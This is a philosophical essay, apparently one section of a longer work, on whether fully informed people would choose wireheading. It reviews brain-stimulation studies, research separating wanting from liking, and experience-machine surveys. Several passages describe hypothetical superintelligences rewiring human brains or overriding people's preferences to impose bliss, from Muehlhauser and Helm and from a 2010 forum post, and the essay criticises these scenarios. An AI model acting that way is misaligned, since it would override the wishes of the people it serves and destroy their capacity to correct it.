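Human patients can describe what stimulation feels like. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients institutionalised with conditions such as epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression. His first aim, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, was to locate the source of these disorders in the brain and perhaps to cure them. He often gave patients a button that controlled their own electrodes, and they typically pressed it eagerly. This did a lot to spread the idea of a pleasure electrode, but Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a report on two patients, concluded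 that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath called his best-known patient B-19. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes him as a 24-year-old gay man who had been repeatedly hospitalised for suicidal depression. In a now-infamous study, Heath used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. B-19 kept pressing his button, but according to the BBC's *The science of addiction* he expressed no delight in the sensations. Heath wondered at the time whether B-19 was just bad at expressing his feelings. He may have been, and one man's failure to express delight is weak evidence about whether he felt any.

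The woman who gave herself an ulcer by turning the dial of her stimulator is a more informative case, because her doctors took measurements. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, report that she was 48 and had the electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. While the current was on, the left side of her body became weak and numb, her verbal abilities got worse, and her stress hormone levels rose. Bursts of maximum current aroused her without bringing her to orgasm, and she kept tampering with the device to get more, despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Prolonged arousal without release sounds at least as much like intense wanting as intense pleasure.

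Some electrodes probably do produce enjoyment. Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 case report of a man with Parkinson's disease who became quite fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator on and off. None of these patients seems to have felt anything close to the unfading bliss that the convergence thesis requires. But their cases don't show that such bliss is impossible, since the last two patients' electrodes were placed to treat pain and Parkinson's disease, not to maximise pleasure.

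### Measuring enjoyment by the face

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues measure enjoyment by how an animal reacts to a taste, rather than by how hard it will work to get it. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and they gape at bitter tastes. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, used a recent version of this test. They delivered a millilitre of weak sugar solution over one minute through a tube in each rat's mouth, so the rat didn't have to seek the sugar or do anything to get it. They filmed the rat's face from below using a mirror, then went through the video frame by frame, counting tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes and head shakes as signs of disgust.

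In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, say they believed this too and expected drugs that block dopamine to make sugar less pleasant to rats. But the drugs did not change the rats' facial reactions to it. The researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two of the main areas involved in reward. Rats with this damage never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but when sugar solution was put in their mouths they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it.

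Raising dopamine increased motivation but again did not change enjoyment. Mutant mice with extra dopamine ran faster for sweet food but showed no more liking when they got it. Current from electrodes in the side of the hypothalamus, a typical place for self-stimulation, made rats eat at least four times as much as normal. Berridge and his colleague Elliot Valenstein expected the food to taste better to these rats, but if anything the rats made more disgusted faces at sugar while the current was on. This counts against the view that Olds's rats were in bliss, though Berridge and Kringelbach allow that the current could still have felt good in itself while making food taste worse.

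People show the same pattern. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want cocaine without reducing how much they enjoy it.

The rats without dopamine also complicate the argument that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is worth having. They seem to have enjoyed the sugar but did nothing to get more. A person in that condition might still judge that her pleasure was good, but the pleasure would not make her pursue it.

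### Small places that amplify pleasure

If dopamine doesn't produce enjoyment, something else must, and Berridge's group looked for it by injecting tiny amounts of drugs into different parts of rats' brains and watching their faces. They found a few "hedonic hotspots", where drugs that act on opioid receptors can double the signs of liking for sugar. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, which might correspond to a cubic centimetre in a person. One takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a reward area. The nucleus accumbens also has a "coldspot" further back, where the same drugs cut liking to about half its normal level. An opioid that activates mu receptors increases rats' desire to eat as much when injected at the coldspot as at the hotspot, so a single injection can make a rat enjoy its food less and want it more.

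The 2026 study found another hotspot, in an area beneath the nucleus accumbens that receives signals about smell. Three drugs each raised liking there to between 173% and 198% of its usual level. In the outer part of the same area, one of them, an opioid, lowered liking to 61%. The experiment used only 13 rats for the hotspot and 12 for the outer part, and it tested only one dose of each drug. Murata and Berridge suggest that the hotspots work as a network, because stimulating the new one seemed to activate two of the others. But neither increase remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of brain regions compared. Earlier experiments are better evidence for a network, because blocking opioid signals in one hotspot prevented another from amplifying liking.

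These findings fit Pearce's emphasis on opioids, but they also show that a drug's effect on enjoyment depends on where it acts. They suggest that a pleasurable wire would be much harder to build than a compulsive one. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting circuit as robust, and suggests that this may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. In the 2026 experiment, the drugs didn't change the rats' facial expressions until they tasted sugar, so the hotspot strengthened an existing pleasure but didn't visibly create one from nothing, as a wire would have to. Rats do come to prefer a place where they have had opioids injected into the nucleus accumbens hotspot, which is some evidence that pleasure can be created this way, but the preference could reflect wanting as well as liking. A superintelligence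 could probably overcome both difficulties. They matter more for interpreting past experiments, because a researcher who put an electrode into the reward system without knowing about hotspots was much more likely to produce craving than bliss.

Food, sex, drugs, music and the sight of loved ones activate strikingly similar networks in the human brain, which Berridge and Kringelbach call a common currency. They point out that brain scanners may miss fine differences between rewards. Shared circuitry doesn't prove that all pleasures share a single feeling, but it is roughly what one would expect if the brain added the same gloss of pleasure to different experiences. It also makes it more plausible that one kind of wire could work for everybody.

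### Do the faces show a feeling?

A rat that licks its lips might not feel anything. The basic circuits for facial expressions like this are in the brainstem, and people can react to a stimulus as if they liked it without noticing any pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach therefore put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction and leave the marks off when they mean the feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has recommended that researchers study only the reactions, not subjective emotions. Berridge and Kringelbach disagree, and argue that a science of pleasure can succeed as the science of perception has.

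Researchers have good reasons to treat rats' facial reactions to taste as more than a reflex. A rat licks its lips at sugar more when it is hungry than when it is full, and people say food tastes better when they are hungry. Rats and people both grimace at strong salt but enjoy it when they are short of salt. Areas much higher in the brain than the brainstem control the reaction. It is reasonable to infer that the faces usually track something like felt pleasure, if rats feel pleasure at all. The inference is less secure when an experimenter has put a drug directly into the brain, because the drug could change the reaction without changing the feeling.

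People with little dopamine still say they enjoy things, so the finding that pleasure survives a loss of dopamine doesn't rest on rats alone. The map of pleasure hotspots depends much more on rats' facial expressions, and researchers have largely extrapolated the human sites from it.

People's reports are also hard to interpret. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine, and users say they feel wonderful. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that these drugs may also trigger the brain's own opioids, or that users may partly mistake heightened wanting for pleasure because everything around them seems more attractive. The first explanation is straightforward, but the second is odd, since someone who feels euphoric presumably is euphoric, whatever chemical caused it.

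### Wanting more without liking more

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more sensitive, so that a syringe or a particular street corner sets off a surge of wanting. The sensitivity can last for years after someone stops. Enjoyment doesn't grow with it and may decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

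In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Similarly, up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. These patients typically don't report intense pleasure.

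Rats can even come to want something painful. Researchers used light to stimulate rats' amygdalas as the rats briefly encountered a rod that gave mild but painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to get back to it. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) traces the effect to a particular group of neurons in the amygdala and proposes it as a laboratory model of addiction, while noting that no human addict has ever had this kind of stimulation.

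Robinson and Berridge think there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting. The theory is their own, however, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still link low dopamine to reduced euphoria. There is less agreement about how much of addiction the theory explains. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls it useful but incomplete, because it gives too little weight to the processes that normally restrain motivation.

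Other critics doubt that the incentive-sensitization theory explains heroin addiction, citing a study in which heroin gave addicted people a euphoric high without any measurable change in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the scans are insensitive, that long heroin use and methadone treatment may have masked the effect, and that two studies of other opioids found a rise in dopamine. The heroin result may be a problem for their account of addiction, but it fits well with the idea that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine.

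### From brain circuits to ultimate desires

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) uses this research to argue against people who think a superintelligence need only maximise pleasure. Muehlhauser first asks them whether they would accept a lifetime of machine-made bliss, which most people refuse. Since people can be wrong about their own desires, he then turns to evidence from the brain. Dopamine can make animals and people want a reward more without making them like it more, and he infers that we want some things themselves, not only the pleasure they usually bring.

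One of his best examples involves rats and salt. Rats normally find very strong salt disgusting. Researchers deprived rats of salt for the first time in their lives and then gave them some, and the rats' brains showed signs of wanting it at the first encounter. The rats had never enjoyed salt that strong, so they couldn't have been pursuing a pleasure they remembered. This is good evidence against a simple form of psychological hedonism, on which creatures come to want whatever has given them pleasure. It also supports Butler, because the appetite came before any enjoyment. A hedonist could say that evolution gave the rats an inborn expectation that the salt would taste good, but an inborn appetite for salt explains the result just as well.

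Muehlhauser's conclusion about people is probably true, but the neuroscience supports it less than he suggests. The "wanting" in these experiments is a pull towards something, often set off by a cue, and it can be unconscious. A man who has given up heroin may feel that pull whenever he sees a spoon, while sincerely wanting never to touch the drug again. Extrapolated preferences are much more like his resolution than like the pull. What produces a desire is also different from what the desire is for. Dopamine could drive every desire a person has, even a desire for nothing but pleasure, without determining what any of them is for.

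A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objects that people who say they want travel or companionship may really want a dopamine hit as well as pleasure, so a proper wire should stimulate wanting too. Such a wire might well make the wirehead livelier, but Parfit's traveller wants the stranger he met on the train to recover, and giving him the sensation of wanting that would not help her.

A stronger reply is that the neuroscience is all correct, but wanting something without liking it is a mistake. The cocaine user who works for a dose he considers worthless and the patient whose medication has turned him into a gambler both seem to have desires that better information and more self-control would remove. The opposite mistake is also common. Someone may love swimming every time she goes but hardly ever go. If idealisation corrected both kinds of mistake, people would want things in proportion to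 how much they enjoyed them, and would want the most enjoyable form of wireheading above everything else.

This is right about the gambler, and probably about the swimmer. But a craving isn't a mistake simply because it exceeds the enjoyment it brings. The drinkers in the ten-year study liked alcohol as much as ever. If a drinker like that disowns his craving, he does so because it conflicts with other things he cares about, such as his marriage or his liver, and not because he has stopped enjoying alcohol. Or a man might visit his late wife's grave every Sunday because he promised he would. He gets no pleasure from it and expects none, but he would be ashamed to stop. To call his desire a mistake because he doesn't enjoy the visits, a defender of the convergence thesis must already assume that pleasure is the standard for correct desires. A brain scan might show strong motivation and very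 little pleasure, but that wouldn't settle the matter, since the man could have reported both himself.

The reply also weakens the defender's own evidence. If wanting without liking is a mistake, Olds's rats can't serve as informed judges of the wire, because their pressing may have been that mistake. Better witnesses would be people who had felt intense pleasure from a wire, with little or no craving, and who could say once the current was off whether they wanted to spend their lives that way.

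## What does it show that many people refuse a life of perfect pleasure?

Nobody has yet felt a wire like that, so philosophers ask people to imagine something comparable. The best-known example is Nozick's experience machine, in which you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain through electrodes. You choose your experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose more, but while you are inside you believe it is all real. Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, and says they needn't stay out to help other people, who can plug in too.

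Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty, or anything else in particular. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world that human beings had made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

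Philosophers have mostly used the example against hedonism about well-being. "Then along comes Nozick," the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025), "and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." But that argument requires inferring what is good for people from what they prefer, which is difficult. Most people want wealth, for instance, and there is nothing wrong with someone who doesn't. The convergence thesis is about what people would want, so an argument against it doesn't need this inference. If a woman understands that the machine would give her far more pleasure than the rest of her life will and still turns it down, pleasure is apparently not all she wants.

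Most philosophers say they would refuse, or lean that way. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that asked members of the profession whether they would enter the experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 77% said no or leaned that way, and 13% said yes (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The editors later wondered whether they should have asked what it would be rational to do (PhilPapers, *Editors' thoughts*), but the question they did ask is more useful for assessing the convergence thesis.

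### Why people say no

The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing and asked them for their reasons. Of these, 66 (84%) preferred to live in reality. Weijers argues in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that many of these refusals had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused were rejecting the terms of the example, for instance because they thought the machine might break down. Another 10% seemed to add something to the example, such as the idea that the machine was scary or unnatural, and 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

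Some students said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers gave similar answers when Guido Löhr surveyed them in 2018. One philosopher could not ignore a husband and son, and another thought his girlfriend would be sad.

Weijers counts answers like these as mistakes, because Nozick had told people to set their dependants aside. That is reasonable if the question is what would be best for the person choosing. But CEV would have to include everything a mother wants, and her wish to look after her son may be her strongest desire that competes with pleasure. If she has to ignore him when she answers a survey, her answer leaves out much of what a defender of the convergence thesis must explain away. Idealisation would presumably remove the fear of a breakdown, however, because a superintelligence could build a reliable machine and an informed person would know that it had. It is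 less clear whether idealisation would remove the objection that the machine is "unnatural", which might express a vague dislike of technology or might be Nozick's third reason in a student's words.

### Finding out that you are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it if they discover they have always been inside. Felipe De Brigard tested this on 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells his scenario, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mix-up and that everything that has ever happened to you was a simulation run by an experience machine. He then asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

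When De Brigard told participants nothing about their life outside, 54% wanted to go back to it. When he said they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, only 13% did. When he said they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did. He concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. This is often called status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

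The 13% that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes is three students who chose prison over the machine. Quoting only that figure makes it look as if hardly anyone cares about reality once they start from inside the machine. The version with no details is a fairer comparison. Over half of that group gave up a familiar life for one they knew nothing about, which someone who wanted only pleasure would have had no obvious reason to do. The Monaco version is also hard for psychological hedonism to explain, because half the group turned down what sounds like a very pleasant life.

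De Brigard's results weaken Nozick's explanation, since many people evidently don't mind much whether their surroundings are simulated. They may care more about keeping the people and projects they know. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that unplugging would end all their existing relationships. When De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Smith gave a similar version to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed. Someone who wants to keep her husband, even after learning that he is simulated, isn't just averse to change. Her desire supports the convergence thesis no more than a desire for reality would, because she wants one particular person, not the most pleasant company available.

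De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion. He adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where some people find meaning and fulfilment. This is good evidence that people can live happily in artificial surroundings, but the other people in Second Life are real, so it is little evidence of how many would accept a world with nobody else in it.

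### Choosing for Boris

De Brigard's scenario makes the machine the status quo, which removes the bias against it but creates one in its favour. Weijers tried to avoid both. He described a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked roughly 80 students what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 55% chose the machine.

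Only 16% accepted Nozick's original offer, but *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that changes to the scenario raised acceptance. A cleaner version, in which you have already tried the machine, raised it by 16 percentage points. Making the choice for a stranger added 12 more, and specifying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12.

Weijers thinks people choose more rationally for a stranger because they are less attached to his present life. They also know less about him. If you were choosing for a friend, you might know that she had spent ten years on a book and would hate to leave it unfinished, but all you know about Boris is where he has enjoyed himself. It is natural, then, to choose the more enjoyable life for him. Even so, almost half the students chose reality for him, although it would give him much less pleasure.

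In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and 73 of them chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Critics object that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that most said reality mattered in itself.

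That is a good reply, but Boris lost nothing by choosing reality in this version. Even someone who was nearly certain that only pleasure was good for him might choose the real life in case she was wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but perhaps only enough to break a tie. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality, but give pleasure more weight. This would explain why De Brigard's students were so much keener to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. It is also the reading of the surveys that best supports the convergence thesis, since a wire offers a great deal of pleasure.

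Concern for reality is also partly concern for other people. In his 2018 study, Weijers offered a private machine to 140 American adults, and 42% thought they should accept. He told a separate group of 101 that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own. They could never contact each other again, but the machine would provide enhanced versions of them. In this group, 68% thought they should accept. If this is right, universal wireheading might become easier to choose once it had begun, because each person who left would give the others less reason to stay. But about a third of the second group still did not think they should accept.

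Weijers also looked for traits that predicted the choice in the first group. People who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were those interested in virtual reality. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, and neither result replicated in the second group. The connection with depression is still plausible, because someone whose life is going badly has less to give up.

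### A pill, and a machine with nothing in it

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29% of people said they would enter a version of Nozick's experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that produced pleasurable experiences. A pill is more familiar than a machine, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Someone who takes the pill also still sees the world as it is and lives the same life, but feels much better.

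The pill therefore raises the separate question of whether feelings should suit the situation. The bereaved mother who refuses to be cheerful might turn it down for that reason, although she would stay in the real world either way. In this respect the pill resembles Pearce's gradients of bliss more than a wire. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that would improve people's overall functioning, and 89% would take it. People seem willing to change their brains if doing so helps them live the lives they already want.

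In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Kelly Inglis (2021) imagines a future much closer to wireheading, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. She asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

Critics suspect that people imagined the machine as boring or disgusting. That may well be true, and anyone who imagined being bored wasn't considering a life of perfect pleasure. Another objection is that asking about connecting everyone leads people to judge what is morally right, when Inglis wanted to know what they thought was good for each individual. This matters for her argument against hedonism about well-being, but not here, because CEV would also produce a future for everyone and take people's moral wishes into account.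 Hers is only one study, and approving of a future isn't quite the same as choosing it for oneself. Still, it is the most relevant survey result, and it is strong evidence against the idea that people already want what the convergence thesis predicts.

### Wanting things outside one's own head

People may refuse these offers because what they want lies outside their own minds. Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be much more fun than real discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each was surprised by the other's attitude.

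Stock thought the choice depended on how good the pill was. But Yudkowsky wanted to make discoveries, and a better pill would not help him do that. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is their only reason. A writer with a headache may take ibuprofen both to be free of the pain and to finish what he is writing. To show that all desires reduce to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that ever counts, not just that every action produces some.

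Everything Yudkowsky values involves people's experiences at some point, so he would see no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a room that nobody ever entered. But he also wants the experiences to be connected to something real. He wants a discovery to be genuine and somebody to enjoy it. He wouldn't move into a simulated world and fall in love with a mindless character there, even if he could take a pill to forget that she was mindless.

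This is one man's account of his own values, but desires with the same structure are easy to find. Suppose a father sees his daughter about to fall off a cliff. He can pull her back, or he can take a pill that makes him certain he has done so and fills him with relief. He would pull her back, even if the pill would give him much more relief than the rescue.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, extend the argument from one person to the whole universe. They imagine an unstoppable genie that enforces to the letter whatever moral principles someone gives it. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. A machine told to maximise *human* pleasure might instead alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt better than anything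 else. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

The first world is poor evidence for this because it consists of hedonium, and even a psychological hedonist could object to being turned into that. The second is a better test because everyone survives and feels wonderful. Most people would presumably still find it dismal, and it is hard to see what they could object to except the loss of everything other than pleasure.

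Muehlhauser and Helm add that a machine told to satisfy people's desires might similarly rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, so that it would not have to satisfy conflicting wishes. These people would get what they wanted, but that would not be evidence that anyone had wanted it before the rewiring.

### How hedonists explain the refusals

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) offers a hedonist account of why people refuse the experience machine. He holds that the desire for pleasure is central to human motivation and determines how all our other desires form. On this view, people want to stay in touch with reality because doing so has generally made them happier. The machine is an unusual case in which following that desire doesn't make them happier, so refusing the machine doesn't show that anything besides pleasure has value.

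Silverstein may be right about where the desire comes from, but that isn't enough to establish the convergence thesis. If parents reward a child with sweets for telling the truth, she may grow up to be an honest adult who doesn't care for sweets. She now wants to be honest, and a bag of toffees won't satisfy that desire. A defender could say that people would give up their attachment to reality if they learned how they had acquired it. Some might, but the honest woman could learn all about the sweets and see no reason to start lying.

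A more modest explanation is that people dread the moment of plugging in. Nozick tells them to ignore any short-term distress for the sake of long-term pleasure, but people put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be glad they went. Dread probably accounts for some refusals, but it can't explain why so many people chose reality for Boris, because they would not be plugged in themselves.

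Crisp, who is a hedonist, asks us to compare the lives of two women. One writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism about well-being implies that the two lives are equally good for the women living them, but most of us think the first is better. Crisp suggests that this belief may be left over from our ancestors, who had practical reasons to admire accomplishment and came to treat it as valuable in itself.

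De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a different explanation. The first woman's discoveries help other people and the second woman's don't, so we may be judging that the first life is morally better and mistaking this for a judgement about what is good for her. This is a good defence of hedonism about well-being, but it assumes that people care about helping others, apart from how their own lives feel. If they are right, idealisation would have to remove this widespread desire too for the convergence thesis to be true.

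### Is the refusal out of date?

In a 2010 forum post, an advocate of wireheading argues that people should stop resisting it. He accepts that people find meaning in exploring the world and in creating things for others to explore. But he says the value of these activities lies in the enjoyment they bring, which a superintelligence able to rewire brains could produce directly and more efficiently. In his view, we are wary of pleasure because anyone who stops exploring and creating in our world will suffer for it. He thinks this danger would disappear once a superintelligence was looking after us, and he sees little difference between the resulting life and the Christian heaven.

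He is partly right about where the wariness comes from. Some of the students in Weijers's survey refused because they didn't trust the machine or because other people depended on them, and a superintelligence might deal with both concerns. One of the post's critics conceded that if nothing he did could affect the world, he might as well wirehead. The jump to 68% among people whose families had already gone suggests that many others feel the same way.

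But the post also says that if people still object, that is "tough luck", and the superintelligence can change their preferences until they want eternal bliss. If the refusal were only a leftover fear, this would be unnecessary, because people would change their own minds once they understood that they were safe. The post makes a utilitarian argument about what a superintelligence ought to do. This doesn't support the convergence thesis, which says that people's own preferences would lead them to the wire, without a superintelligence changing those preferences first, as in the genie example.

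### Imagined answers to a better offer

The experience machine is also more attractive than the wire. Boris would still seem to make his own decisions, struggle towards goals and feel grief, and the 68% who accepted a private machine expected to see their families there. A wire provides none of this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which uses the thought experiment as an argument against hedonism, blurs the two by describing the machine as giving "unlimited sensory pleasure". Someone who accepts a rich imaginary life has not agreed to lie still and feel wonderful, so the surveys that favour the machine give little support to the convergence thesis. Most people who refuse the machine would probably refuse the wire as well. The exceptions are those who object only to being deceived, since a wirehead need not believe anything false.

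Many of the people surveyed probably had no settled view, since the share accepting some version of the machine ranged from 16% to 68% depending on the details. Weijers's students filled in a form at the beginning or end of a lecture, and none of them had ever felt anything like what he was offering. CEV would extrapolate from answers like these. A defender of the convergence thesis can say that people who turn down perfect pleasure are like Fred, who asks for box A because he doesn't know what is in the other box.

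## Would a fully informed person choose to be wireheaded?

Fred can learn that the diamond is in box B by looking inside. Informing someone about wireheading is harder, because she doesn't know how it feels. She could read a description of the bliss, imagine it vividly, or try it for an afternoon, and each might leave her with a different preference.

Philosophers have long argued about how much an idealised person should know, mostly without wireheading in mind. Many hoped to define what is good for someone as what she would want if she were better informed. Loeb (1995), who rejects these theories, traces their appeal to the ideas that what is good for a person must be able to motivate her and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones.

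The theories differ in what they give the idealised person. Sidgwick considered giving her a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what she would get. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting one's desires with relevant information (quoted in Murphy 1999). Michael Smith requires her to have all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and to deliberate correctly, which includes using her imagination. According to Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Smith also requires that she not be depressed or apathetic, and that she care whether her desires are coherent and justified. David Lewis wanted her to have completely accurate powers of imagination but did not require her to have all the facts (Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*).

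Peter Railton made the idealised person an adviser, asking what someone's fully informed self would want the actual person to want. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, explain why this might be necessary. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Rosati (1995) called such accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that extrapolating one person's preferences, which they call personal CEV, is very similar, so objections to Ideal Advisor theories may apply to it too.

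### Sotala's dilemma

In a comment on the forum post that compared wireheading to heaven, Wei Dai suggested that a friendly superintelligence might tell us that we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, replied that this would not show that we had been wrong about what we want. If someone doesn't want a thing, tries it, and then wants it, Sotala says that she was not mistaken before, because the experience altered her brain and changed what she wants.

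He supports this with the case of an "anti-wirehead". Suppose surgeons rewire a man so that he feels excruciating pain but tries to stay in that state, and struggles to return to it if the pain stops. Few people would say the man has discovered that he wanted agony all along.

Wei Dai agreed about the anti-wirehead but thought the case differed from his own. A man who merely knew what the agony was like would refuse it. He accepts it only after surgery has changed him, which Wei Dai compared to brain damage. Wei Dai would count changes of preference that come from new evidence, working out what follows from one's beliefs, or correcting an earlier error, and he classed knowledge of how the wire feels as evidence. He asked Sotala to imagine choosing between two unfamiliar ice creams. You pick the red one because you like red, and a superintelligence then predicts that you would choose the blue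 one if you knew how they tasted. Wei Dai thought you would surely switch.

Sotala said that he would, because he had wanted the tastier ice cream all along. But he thought people could know about the wire in two ways, in the abstract and by experience. People who refuse it already know in the abstract that it would be the best feeling possible. They lack the experience, and remembering an experience doesn't bring it back. Sotala argued that if a superintelligence gave someone a memory of the wire with no emotional pull, she would have the same information in a different format, and her preferences would stay the same. If the memory came with a longing to return, the superintelligence would have changed her.

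This dilemma overlooks the possibility that information could change a person's choice without changing her underlying desires. Wei Dai pointed out that knowing a feeling is the best possible doesn't tell you how good it is, and Sotala conceded the point. Suppose a woman would give up her career for a life a hundred times as pleasant as her present one, but not for one only ten times as pleasant. If she learns that the wire is a thousand times as pleasant, she will accept it. Someone who wouldn't leave her daughter for any amount of bliss would still refuse. Better information could therefore turn refusals into acceptances, but only among people who were already willing to make the trade for enough pleasure. Sotala doubted that there were many such people, but nobody knows how many there are.

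A memory with no pull would probably also be inaccurate. On Sidgwick's definition, a pleasure seems desirable to the person feeling it, so a memory that omitted this would omit the part that matters. But an experience can seem worth having without causing a craving, since wanting and liking are separate. The fairest memory of the wire would preserve how good it seemed and leave out any compulsion. Someone with that memory would have a stronger reason to choose the wire, which she could weigh against her other reasons.

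One commenter on Sotala's post gave a better reply to the comparison with Fred. A man who refuses sushi because he expects to find it disgusting, and then loves it, made a false prediction. People who refuse wireheading usually predict, correctly, that they would enjoy it immensely. They may underestimate how much, but they are much less ignorant than Fred.

Another commenter thought it neurotic to want the best possible life but only if the enjoyment doesn't come from a wire, because someone with that preference might welcome every small improvement to her mind that led up to wireheading. It would be neurotic if she objected to the wire the way someone might object to food for being blue. But most people who refuse wireheading object to what they would lose, and enough small improvements could take that away too.

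Sotala's title claims too much. He admitted in the discussion that people can be mistaken about their wants in the ordinary sense of the phrase. But he also observed that an engineer could build a wire that left people desperate for more, one that left them indifferent to whether it continued, or even one that they enjoyed throughout while wanting it to stop. This observation still holds despite his concession, so what people say after trying a wire depends partly on which kind they tried.

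### The same two experiences in a different order

Suppose Maria has no children, and a superintelligence works out what she would want after trying both three months of wireheading designed to cause no craving and five years of raising a daughter.

In one version she tries the wire first, and afterwards everything else seems flat. She looks after the girl conscientiously, but she compares every good afternoon with the wire and never becomes very attached to her. At the end she wants to go back to the wire for good.

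In the other version, Maria raises her daughter first and comes to adore her. The wire is just as blissful as before. But when the current stops, she realises that she has not thought about her daughter once in three months. She is horrified and never wants to touch the wire again.

Real people might not react in these ways, but neither reaction is far-fetched. Both Marias have had the same two kinds of experience, and neither has to have a false belief or to have reasoned badly. Each can also explain why the other is wrong. The mother will say that the wire numbed the other Maria to ordinary love, and the other Maria will say that five years of attachment have left the mother unable to judge pleasure on its merits.

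Sobel describes how the organisers of an ice-cream tasting can avoid this kind of problem by cleansing people's palates between flavours, making sure they are equally hungry each time, and varying the order. This works because the effect of one flavour on the next is small and soon passes. No similar precaution could remove the effect of having loved a child. In Sobel's more modest example, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience one as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

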